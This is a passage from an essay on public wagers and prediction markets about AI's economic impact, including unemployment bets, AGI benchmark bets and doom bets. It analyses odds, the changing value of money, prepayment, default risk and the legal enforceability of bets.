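The rest concern employment in professional and business services, the stock market, inflation, profits, inequality and the extra pay that graduates earn.

Most of these limits are so wide that deBoer could meet them even in an economic disaster. Unemployment of 17% would be within his 18% limit, yet it would mean the worst slump in the United States since the 1930s. He chose 18% partly because unemployment had reached about 15% during the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to AI. In a comment on Kling's blog, he wrote that he found it hard to set limits that an ordinary catastrophe would not break. But the wide limits make the bet less informative. Amodei warned of unemployment between 10 and 20%, so if it reached 16%, he could be right and deBoer would still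 meet this condition.

But the rule that all 17 conditions must hold makes the bet harder for deBoer to win. If the conditions were independent, his chance of winning would be the product of the 17 prices, or 8%. If they all failed together or not at all, it would be close to the lowest price, 71%. The second case is closer to how real economies behave, because a crash that breaks one condition will probably break several. In late February 2026, 182 traders put his chance at 61% in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* The economist Arnold Kling gave him about 60% in *AI and the Economy*, but expects many or all of the limits to be breached within six or eight years.

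deBoer's most dangerous condition is the one about occupations, because he didn't say what an "occupational category" is. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into 23 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations. If each had a 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs in three years, independently of the others, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.999^23, or 2%, for the major groups, and 1 − 0.999^800, or 55%, for the detailed occupations. Manifold's traders argued about which he meant, and one of them named interpreters and translators as an occupation that AI might well halve. deBoer could then lose $5,000 in an economy that almost everyone would call normal. One of his readers suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs.

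Changes in the official job categories can also distort employment figures. A Manifold user observed that the government had expected employment in healthcare support to grow by 23% from 2014 to 2024, and that it grew by 88%. The forecast looks worse than it was, because part of the rise came from a new classification that moved personal care aides into healthcare support from another group. That other group shrank on paper, although the aides still had their jobs.

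Alexander turned the offer down. He replied that AI as capable as a person would probably arrive in the early 2030s and take a few years to have such large effects, and added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game" (quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*). According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer regards this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one.

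The charge is unfair to Alexander, though it may be fair to others. His figures in *My AI Opinions* imply only about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.25) that AI will be able to do most knowledge jobs by 2027 and that employers will then hand over half of that work within three years. An even-money bet for 2029 would need a 50% chance to break even. Even at Manifold's 39% chance that at least one condition would fail, his expected loss would have been $1,100.

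But his counter-offer also has a problem, because deBoer wrote the limits for three years and some of them are easy to break over ten. GDP would pass the 35% limit if it grew by slightly more than 3% a year, as it did in the 1990s. Share prices would pass their 225% limit if they rose by about 12.5% a year. If Alexander and deBoer had only changed the date to 2036, an ordinary boom could have won Alexander the bet.

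### Unemployment in 2027

In May 2025, Grilo and David Manheim agreed a simpler bet (Grilo 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*). If the monthly US unemployment rate averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo will give $2,000 to a charity that Manheim chooses. If not, Manheim will give $1,000 to one that Grilo chooses. Both break even if the chance of unemployment averaging more than 8% is one-third.

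Grilo is well ahead. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. If it is still 4.0% in December and then rises by the same amount every month, it would have to rise by about 0.62 points a month for the 2027 average to pass 8%. Roughly a million more people would become unemployed each month, and the rate would reach 11.4% by December 2027. Braff's *AI Employment Futures* reports that in the first half of 2026, Metaculus users expected a rate of 6.19% for 2027, which was already too low for Manheim to win.

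Even a win for Manheim would be hard to interpret. He said he was only partly betting on AI, and also expected American economic policy to cause a recession. In his view, either the AI companies would do well and displace workers, or they would do badly and the stock market would crash. Both could raise unemployment, so he could win the bet in either case. A different kind of shock might also be enough, since unemployment averaged 8.1% in 2020.

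Manheim considered the odds close to fair and took the bet mainly to put his pessimism on record. Dan Keys, commenting on the announcement, wished people would make only bets they expect to be very profitable. He reasoned that when both sides expect a large gain, outsiders learn that the odds are well inside the gap between two sincere opinions. If one side bets at odds it considers fair, perhaps to look principled, the odds roughly reflect only that side's opinion. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, thought 3 to 1 or better would have been nearer the midpoint. Grilo offered Kwa similar terms for 2029, at $10,000 against $5,000, but Kwa declined because he had no strong view.

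The two men take the rate from FRED, a public database of economic statistics, but did not agree in advance what to do if the figures stopped or changed. When a reader asked, Grilo said they could use a similar source. Manheim later suggested choosing an arbiter or calling off the bet if politics halted data collection. A government shutdown stopped the collection of household data in October 2025, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month. If that happened again in 2027, the bettors would have to decide whether an average of 11 months counts.

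### Benchmarks without economic effects

In 2022 a forum post gave a better than 30% chance that dangerously capable AI was three to seven years away. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this far too high and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones and bet that AI would pass no more than one of them:

- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a set of exam questions
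- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems
- more than 80% on the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run that used a billion dollars' worth of hardware or an equally extreme amount of computing
- a robot that could wash dishes and put them away about as fast as a person
- a Tesla that could drive 100,000 miles by itself with fewer than one major mistake

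Two people accepted, Tomás B. with a deadline of January 2026 and Nathan Helm-Burger with a deadline of January 2030. Both won early. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December of that year.

Explaining what went wrong, Barnett said he had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH and looked at the problems himself only after making the bet. He found that most of them needed little more than putting numbers into a formula. The best published score had been only 6.9%, but it came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model, and was low mainly because nobody had tried very hard. Programs could also pass the tests in APPS without being correct. Of the seven milestones, he still thought the one about dishes was a good choice.

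The concession was good evidence that AI was improving faster than Barnett and Besiroglu had expected, but not that jobs were about to disappear. AI has since met the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and unemployment is 4%. Barnett had warned from the start of "a huge gap" between good test scores and a transformed economy. He had chosen benchmarks because they would also be acceptable to people who expect a sudden takeoff with little economic effect beforehand. A bet on work that customers pay for, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, would be more relevant to jobs, though it would still test AI's abilities rather than how employers use them.

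The odds also made it hard to learn anything from people who refused to bet. Anyone who took the 2030 bet needed at least a 75% chance of winning, but the forum post had claimed only a little over 30%. Barnett replied, correctly, that the milestones were much easier than dangerous AI, so a believer should have given them a higher probability, but 75% is much higher than 30%. When a reader later suggested that the small number of takers showed what people really believed, Barnett answered that few people had realised how weak the benchmarks were.

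### Prediction markets on job losses

A prediction market combines many people's bets into a price, which is only as reliable as the market's rules and the money behind it. In Manifold's *In what year will AI take 25% of human jobs?*, traders gave a 29% chance to the 2030s and 25% to the 2040s. Only six people had traded, and the options didn't include "never" or any date before 2030.

Its rules are a bigger problem than its prices. The question settles if either of two conditions is met, whatever the cause. The first is that the government's broadest unemployment rate, which also counts people who have given up looking and part-time workers who want more hours, reaches 25%. That rate reached about 23% in April 2020, so a slightly worse pandemic would have settled the question without AI being the cause. The second is that labour force participation "drops by 25% or more" from 62.5%. This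 could mean a fall of a quarter, to 46.9%, or a fall of 25 percentage points, to 37.5%. The difference between the two is about 26 million people in today's adult population.

Vague rules can cause disputes even in markets with many traders or real money. Braff lists a Manifold question, which stood at 44%, on whether AI will have caused a visible break in the trend of US unemployment or GDP by 2028. Two traders could look at the same graph in 2028 and disagree about whether the break was visible. In February 2026, funding lapsed for a single US department, Homeland Security. According to a commenter on Kling's blog, Kalshi apparently treated this as a government shutdown, while traders on Polymarket concluded that Polymarket's rules required federal offices to close generally. People who had paid high prices for "yes" on Polymarket suddenly lost everything they had bet.

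Prices can also mislead on questions that take years to settle, because traders' money is tied up until then. On Manifold, the claim that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, will stay below deBoer's limit of 0.60 trades at 92%. A trader who is certain of it can earn 8.7% over almost three years, or about 3% a year, and may well have better uses for the money. The price of a near-certain event can therefore stay well below 100%, so a price of 92% does not necessarily mean there is an 8% chance of the Gini reaching 0.60. The distortion could be much larger for a question that settles in 2041.

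### A criterion for labour obsolescence by 2041

A bet on labour obsolescence itself has to test whether few people can earn a living by working and whether machines are the reason. The unemployment rate is a poor test because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Employment is better, but the official survey counts people as employed if they do one hour of paid work in a week, however little they earn, so it makes more sense to measure earnings.

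Here is a possible criterion. The believer wins if, in any calendar year up to and including 2041, all of the following are true of the United States:

1. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who earn at least $20,000 a year from their own work, in 2026 dollars, is less than a quarter of what it was in 2026.
2. Real GDP per person, counting only human beings, is at least as high as in 2026.
3. At least two of three named arbiters agree that most of the people below $20,000 could not have earned that much if they had tried.

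Otherwise the sceptic wins. If 70% of people in that age group earned at least $20,000 in 2026, for example, the share would have to fall below 17.5% for the sceptic to lose. The $20,000 limit is low by present standards. International Business Times reports that average private-sector pay in November 2026 was $38.10 an hour for a 34.4-hour week, which comes to about $68,000 a year. The age group excludes most students and pensioners, so an ageing population would have little effect on the share.

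The condition on output is meant to exclude recessions, wars and pandemics, which reduce what the country produces as well as destroying jobs. If three-quarters of the people who used to earn a living no longer do, and the country produces as much per person as before, machines must be doing most of the work. Measuring output is safer than asking an arbiter what caused the job losses, since economists still dispute the cause in the case of young programmers. The condition is also much easier to meet than the GDP condition in the growth bet, because output only has to avoid falling.

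| What happens by 2041 | Earnings | Output | Arbiters | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do most work and wages collapse | Met | Met | Met | Believer |
| A depression destroys most jobs | Met | Not met | Met | Sceptic |
| Machines take today's jobs, but people find new ones at good pay | Not met | Met | Not needed | Sceptic |
| A generous public income lets people stop working, though employers would still pay them well | Met | Met | Not met | Sceptic |

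The bet needs arbiters because of the last row, which resembles Musk's forecast that work will become optional. No published statistic measures what people could have earned if they had tried, so this part of the criterion depends on judgement. The bettors should therefore name the arbiters and some replacements now, while neither side knows whom they will favour. The criterion would also give the wrong result if machines took most jobs and the loss of wages then caused a slump so deep that output fell below its 2026 level. The sceptic would then win even though labour was obsolete.

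The Census Bureau asks about the previous year's earnings every spring and usually publishes the results in September, so a bet on 2041 would settle in autumn 2042. The terms should keep the 2026 definitions for as long as anyone can calculate the figures from the survey's records, and require the arbiters to choose a substitute if the survey ends.

The same two people could also make earlier bets, so that they don't have to wait 16 years for a result. For 2029, they could bet on whether at least three detailed occupations, each with 500,000 or more workers in May 2026, have lost 30% of their jobs by May 2029. The minimum size excludes tiny categories, and the bettors would leave out any occupation that the government had redefined. For 2033, they could bet on whether the share of all adults with a job has averaged less than 50% in any calendar year. That share was 59.3% in November 2026,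 according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), and about 51% in the worst month of the pandemic. In both bets, output per person would again have to be at least as high as in 2026.

A fall below 50% by 2033 would be a far larger drop than most economists expect even by 2050, though about half of all adults would still be working. Of the three bets, the believer is most likely to win the 2029 one, which tests whether employers have begun to replace people on a large scale.

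To price the bets, each side first writes down its own probabilities. The figures below are invented, and the believer risks $100 each time.

| Bet | Believer's probability | Sceptic's probability | Odds | Break-even probability | Believer's expected gain | Sceptic's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three large occupations shrink by 2029 | 50% | 15% | 2 to 1 | 33% | $50 | $55 |
| Fewer than half of adults have jobs by 2033 | 20% | 1% | 9 to 1 | 10% | $100 | $90 |
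| Labour is obsolete by 2041 | 30% | 1% | 7 to 1 | 12.5% | $140 | $92 |

Both people expect a good profit from every bet, as Keys recommended. The believer needs all three conditions to be met, so he should not base his 30% on the earnings condition alone. He should also check that $700 would still be worth having in 2042 if he were right.

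## Odds and payment when money may change in value

The break-even probabilities so far assume that a dollar is equally useful to the winner whichever way a bet goes. But after labour obsolescence, a dollar might be worth little to someone living in abundance and a great deal to someone who has lost her wages, so the same odds can attract people with different beliefs. If the sceptic pays in advance, this removes part of the problem, but the bet then depends on interest rates and on whether the believer will repay.

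### Why 4 to 1 doesn't always mean 20%

Let *m* be the worth of a dollar to the believer if the event happens, divided by its worth to him if it doesn't. If he risks $1 to win $4, he breaks even when

4*mp* − (1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = 1/(1 + 4*m*)

| *m* | Break-even probability at 4 to 1 | Odds that would make it 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 8 to 1 |
| 1/4 | 50% | 16 to 1 |
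| 1/10 | 71% | 40 to 1 |
| 0 | He should never accept | None |

If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, *m* is 1/4 for a believer who expects obsolescence to make him four times as rich as he would otherwise be. He should refuse to bet on obsolescence at 4 to 1 even if he thinks it 40% likely. An onlooker who assumed that *m* was 1 would wrongly conclude from his refusal that he thought the chance was below 20%.

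The terms of the growth bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, give an "implied probability" of 20%. That figure is correct only if *m* is 1, though the error may be small. If the bettors were just 15% richer when output per person jumped by 15%, *m* would be 1/1.15, or 0.87, and the break-even probability would be 22%. The break-even probability would be higher if they expected the jump to begin a long boom.

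For the bet on labour obsolescence by 2041, the correction could change the believer's decision. He put the chance at 30% and would risk $100 to win $700. He gains on average only if 0.3 × 7*m* is more than 0.7, so *m* must be above one-third. The bet on three large occupations by 2029 avoids most of this difficulty, since money will probably be worth about the same to him in 2029 whoever wins.

### When the bet is insurance

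Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year, has no savings, and would live on $10,000 of public support if machines took her job. By the same rule, a dollar would then be worth four times as much to her, so *m* is 4 and her break-even probability at odds of 4 to 1 is about 6%.

If she thinks obsolescence is 10% likely, she should take the believer's side, even though she expects to lose an average of 50 cents per dollar she bets (0.1 × $4 − 0.9 × $1). People buy fire insurance for the same reason, without expecting their houses to burn down. But the protection would be modest. If she could spare $500 for the bet, winning would bring her $2,000, about two and a half weeks of her old pay.

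An investor who agrees with her that the chance is 10% could still take the other side. He would gain 50 cents on average, and if his shares would make him rich in an automated economy, he would hardly miss the $4 he might have to pay. So a bet between two people doesn't show that they disagree about the probability.

The risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor owns, as the economist Noah Smith pointed out in a 2013 post quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*. Dourado adds in *Some points on betting* that much of what anyone owns is never traded. For most workers, the largest such asset is their future pay, which labour obsolescence would destroy. Financial markets raise the same difficulty because, as Chow and colleagues explain, prices give more weight to outcomes in which people would value money more.

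A bet from May 2025 shows how much this can matter. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026 and receive $25,000 if there was. If *m* is 1, Remmelt breaks even when the probability of a crash is about 17%. Abramovitch put that probability at about 4% and Remmelt at about 25%, but eleven days after the announcement Remmelt lowered his figure to 12.5% and said he now expected to lose money on average.

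He kept the bet, which he had described as a hedge. If the market crashed, he planned to spend the winnings on organising communities against the weakened AI companies. If the probability of a crash was one-eighth, he would break even if a dollar did 1.4 times as much good after a crash as it would without one, because his expected gain (0.125 × 5 × 1.4) would equal his expected loss (0.875 × 1). Someone who knew only the stakes would have inferred that he put the probability of a crash above one-sixth, but by then his estimate was lower.

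### Paying in advance

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if he is right, so *m* is zero and no odds are good enough. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having the sceptic pay first. Caplan gives the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth.

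To find the break-even probability, suppose the sceptic pays $1 now and the believer repays *M* dollars after *T* years if the event hasn't happened. Let *r* be the real interest rate, and suppose a dollar today is worth as much to the believer as (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars in year *T* if life goes on as usual. Money will be worthless to him if the event happens, so he spends the dollar beforehand. He has to repay only with probability 1 − *p*, and he breaks even when

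(1 + *r*)^*T* = (1 − *p*)*M*, so *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T*/*M*

The table shows what this means when the believer repays double and the interest rate is 5%.

| Years until repayment | What $1 would grow to at 5% | Believer's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67 | $1.20 | 40% |
| 10 | $1.63 | 19% |
| 13 | $1.89 | 6% |
| 16 | $2.18 | Below zero |

So over 13 years, Yudkowsky needed to believe only that the chance of doom was above 6%, although "double or nothing" sounds like a bet at even odds. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will repay $500, also adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date in 2030. Because this bet runs for less than four years, Colbourn's break-even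 probability is at least 39%.

Over 16 years, repaying double costs the believer less than a loan at 5%, so the bet would be worth taking even if he thought the event impossible. The bet on labour obsolescence by 2041, which would settle in 2042, therefore needs a larger multiple. For a break-even probability of 12.5%, the same as at odds of 7 to 1, he would have to repay about 2.5 times what he received (2.18/0.875). At his own estimate of 30%, he should accept any multiple up to about 3.1.

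### Grilo's bet with Colbourn

Colbourn had already made a larger bet with Vasco Grilo, who also bet against David Manheim on unemployment. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, reports that Colbourn expected AGI within five years and thought it would bring a 90% chance of doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for American inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice in January 2028.

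Grilo noted that shares had returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900. At that rate, his €10,000 would have grown by a factor of 1.20 over the 3.67 years of the bet, so he needed at least 60% of the promised repayment (1.20/2) to do better than shares. He expected to get 90% of the potential benefit.

Colbourn put his chance of not having to repay at about 50%, above his break-even probability of 40%. With interest at 5%, the bet was therefore mildly favourable to him on his own beliefs, provided he had no cheaper way to borrow. Grilo wrote that Colbourn expected to lose a little, because Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, but that calculation leaves out interest.

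The bet is about extinction by the end of 2027, not job losses. If AI took every job that year and everyone survived, Colbourn would lose and owe €20,000, possibly with no income to pay it from.

### Cheaper loans and the risk of default

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the announcement, objected that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Repaying double after 3.67 years is like paying about 21% interest a year on top of inflation. Colbourn wouldn't have to repay a bank after human extinction either, so the loan would be better for him however likely he thinks extinction is. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise and he might lose his collateral.

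He also said his main reason for betting was to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. If a loan was available on Stein-Perlman's terms, he paid at least €5,000 for the publicity. Another commenter disliked this because when people bet at a loss to promote a cause, their bets reveal less about what they believe.

The loan objection is weaker for a bet on labour obsolescence. Banks would probably still exist in an automated economy and still expect repayment, so a worker with a bank loan could lose her wages and still owe the debt. If she had instead taken payment in advance on a bet that labour would become obsolete, she would owe nothing. For her, that protection may be worth agreeing that, if she loses the bet, she will repay somewhat more than a bank would require.

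Default is a more serious problem. A commenter on Grilo's post argued that someone who expects the world to end within four years has every reason to spend all his money and worry about his reputation only if he survives. Colbourn replied that this willingness to damage shared trust for short-term gain had helped create the danger from AI. But if Colbourn sets aside €20,000 to guarantee repayment, the bet gives him no extra money to spend, and he could have donated €10,000 of his own instead. He expected to avoid this problem because he thought his risky investments would more than double in value if the world survived.

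In an ordinary bet on labour obsolescence, the sceptic may be unable to pay if she loses, because she would owe the believer $700 just when her own work had lost its value. If *d* is the chance that she would pay, the believer's break-even probability at 4 to 1 is 1/(1 + 4*md*). This is 50% when *m* and *d* are both one-half, compared with 20% when both are 1. Payment in advance works better because the sceptic pays while she has a salary, and the believer repays only if people can still earn a living.

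### Escrow, honour and the law

Bettors can reduce the risk of default by putting the stakes in escrow, where a third party holds them. The growth bet has no escrow and relies on the bettors' honour and reputations. It consists of three separate bets between pairs, so if Ho owed Albanie and Cohen $200,000 and failed to pay, Moll would not have to cover his debt.

Escrow would have been expensive. If the third party held the $300,000 at stake in cash, the bettors would give up about $130,000 in earnings by the end of 2033, assuming a real return of 5%. They would also have to trust the third party. Colbourn considered escrow and automatic cryptocurrency contracts for other bets, but the contracts would need collateral worth far more than the bet in case prices crashed.

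Relying on a bettor's honour requires no deposit, but it is less dependable among strangers. The website Long Bets, which registers public predictions, charges a $50 fee but doesn't make predictors pay their $200 stakes in advance. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern expected most of these predictors to back out, delay or argue about technicalities if someone accepted their bets. A bettor may also die during a 16-year bet. Yudkowsky's terms pass his debt to his main heir only if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

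Whether a winner can enforce a bet in court depends on where the bettors live. In Great Britain, *Legality and Enforceability of Gambling Contracts*, part of the Gambling Act 2005, allows gambling contracts to be enforced, though other kinds of unlawfulness can still prevent this. In New York, the State Senate's *Illegal wagers, bets and stakes* (2014) makes bets on any "unknown or contingent event" unlawful, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-411* makes contracts based on them void, so the believer would have no claim in court if the sceptic refused to pay.

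North Carolina's law, set out in the General Assembly's *Gaming Contracts and Futures*, is similar but exempts authorised sports bets. It also voids agreements to repay money lent for betting. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told Colbourn that a contract using his house as security would probably be unenforceable. Anyone planning a large bet should get legal advice before relying on such a contract.

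### Inflation, shares and charities

Prices could change a lot in 16 years, so it makes sense to index the stakes to consumer prices, as the growth bet and all three prepaid bets do. Caplan and Yudkowsky also agreed to choose another index, or ask a third party, if the official one changed or became unreliable. But indexing preserves only the money's purchasing power. If obsolescence made the believer four times richer, even an inflation-adjusted dollar would be worth only a quarter as much to him.

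Betting shares instead of money might help. Suppose both sides bet units of a global share fund, and each unit would be worth four times as much if labour became obsolete as it would otherwise. For someone whose *m* is 1/4, winning a unit would then be worth the same in either case (4 × 1/4 = 1), and odds of 4 to 1 would again mean a probability of 20%. The sceptic could buy the units at the start, so she would have them if she lost. But fast growth doesn't guarantee high share prices, and heavy taxes on the machines' owners might leave the winner with little, in which case betting shares could make *m* even lower.

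Payment to charity changes what *m* measures. If MacAskill wins his part of the growth bet, Moll will send $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. The value of *m* then depends on how much good the charity could do in a fast-growing economy. It might have more urgent work than ever, or it might be too late to help.

Sending the money to charity can also make a bet easier to arrange. Colbourn thought donations reduced the problem of trust, and Grilo found the bet easier to justify to his family because the money went to an organisation. Grilo was used to giving away a few thousand dollars a year and said the bet felt like making a big donation. His stake is therefore weaker evidence of his beliefs, since losing money he would have given away anyway is less painful.

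### Whether people should bet on their beliefs

Economists have argued for years about whether a willingness to bet shows sincerity. Alex Tabarrok, who called a bet "a tax on bullshit", argues in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that the risk of losing money makes people think more carefully and state more precisely what they mean. The bets on AI support his point about precision. deBoer, for example, had to turn "normal" into 17 conditions, and traders then found that one of them had no clear meaning.

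Tabarrok was answering Tyler Cowen, his co-author on the blog, who had told Caplan that small personal bets are more like cheering for a sports team. Cowen argued that such bets are too small to affect how someone lives, so people can make them out of loyalty or pride, and that he would learn more from how a person spends money and time. Tabarrok objected that investments reveal only a few broad beliefs, because there are far more possible futures than assets to buy. But he conceded that bets can mislead too. Smith once bet with two people, each of whom thought him an idiot, and had arranged the bets so that he couldn't lose.

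Caplan goes further than Tabarrok. In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* he calls betting the "gold standard" for finding out what people believe. He argues that people make their decisions separately from one another. Most choose their investments by a simple rule and rarely change them, but someone who has to bet on inflation will think about inflation. This is probably true of most people, and it answers Smith's point well when the stakes are small. It doesn't answer Cowen's, because a small stake also lets people show off for little money. Colbourn too was mainly sending a message, even though his stake was large.

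A large stake is also easier for rich people to risk. A $1,000 bet is two weeks' pay for someone who earns $26,000 a year and about an hour's pay for someone who earns $2 million. A commenter on Remmelt and Abramovitch's bet pointed out that judging how serious bettors are by the dollar amount they stake favours people with higher incomes.

In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a former machine learning engineer offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years. The break-even probability is 91% if *m* is 1, so he is making a strong claim even though the sum is small. He couldn't afford more because he had left a well-paid job three years earlier to work on AI safety. The salary he gave up is probably better evidence of his sincerity than the $1,000, which supports Cowen's advice to look at how people live.

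People also refuse bets for reasons unrelated to whether they believe their own forecasts. The economist Scott Sumner gave several such reasons in a 2024 post on Econlib. He cares little about winning $50 and would feel bad about taking it from a friend. He doubts that strangers would pay, and his wife wouldn't enjoy seeing him lose thousands of dollars. He also expects that if he accepted one bet, hostile readers would pester him with others.

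Cowen worries that a duty to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". Caplan answers in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when others offer constructive criticism. That standard is reasonable for someone who says that 99% unemployment by 2030 is certain, but too harsh for someone who gives obsolescence a 30% chance and explains why, since she already accepts that it probably won't happen.

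Caplan also says he has never met anyone who feared extinction from AI and claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He argues that people who took this fear seriously would borrow. But some can't, as Colbourn found, and others have little use for more money. *How can I bet on short timelines* gave a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. Its author wanted knowledge and help, which he didn't think he could buy. He suggested that colleagues who expected slower progress should act on his dates for five years, after which he would act on theirs.

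Caplan's test doesn't work for labour obsolescence. A worker who expects to lose her wages but still have to pay her debts should borrow less and save more, so her refusal to take out a large loan may be a sign that she believes the forecast.
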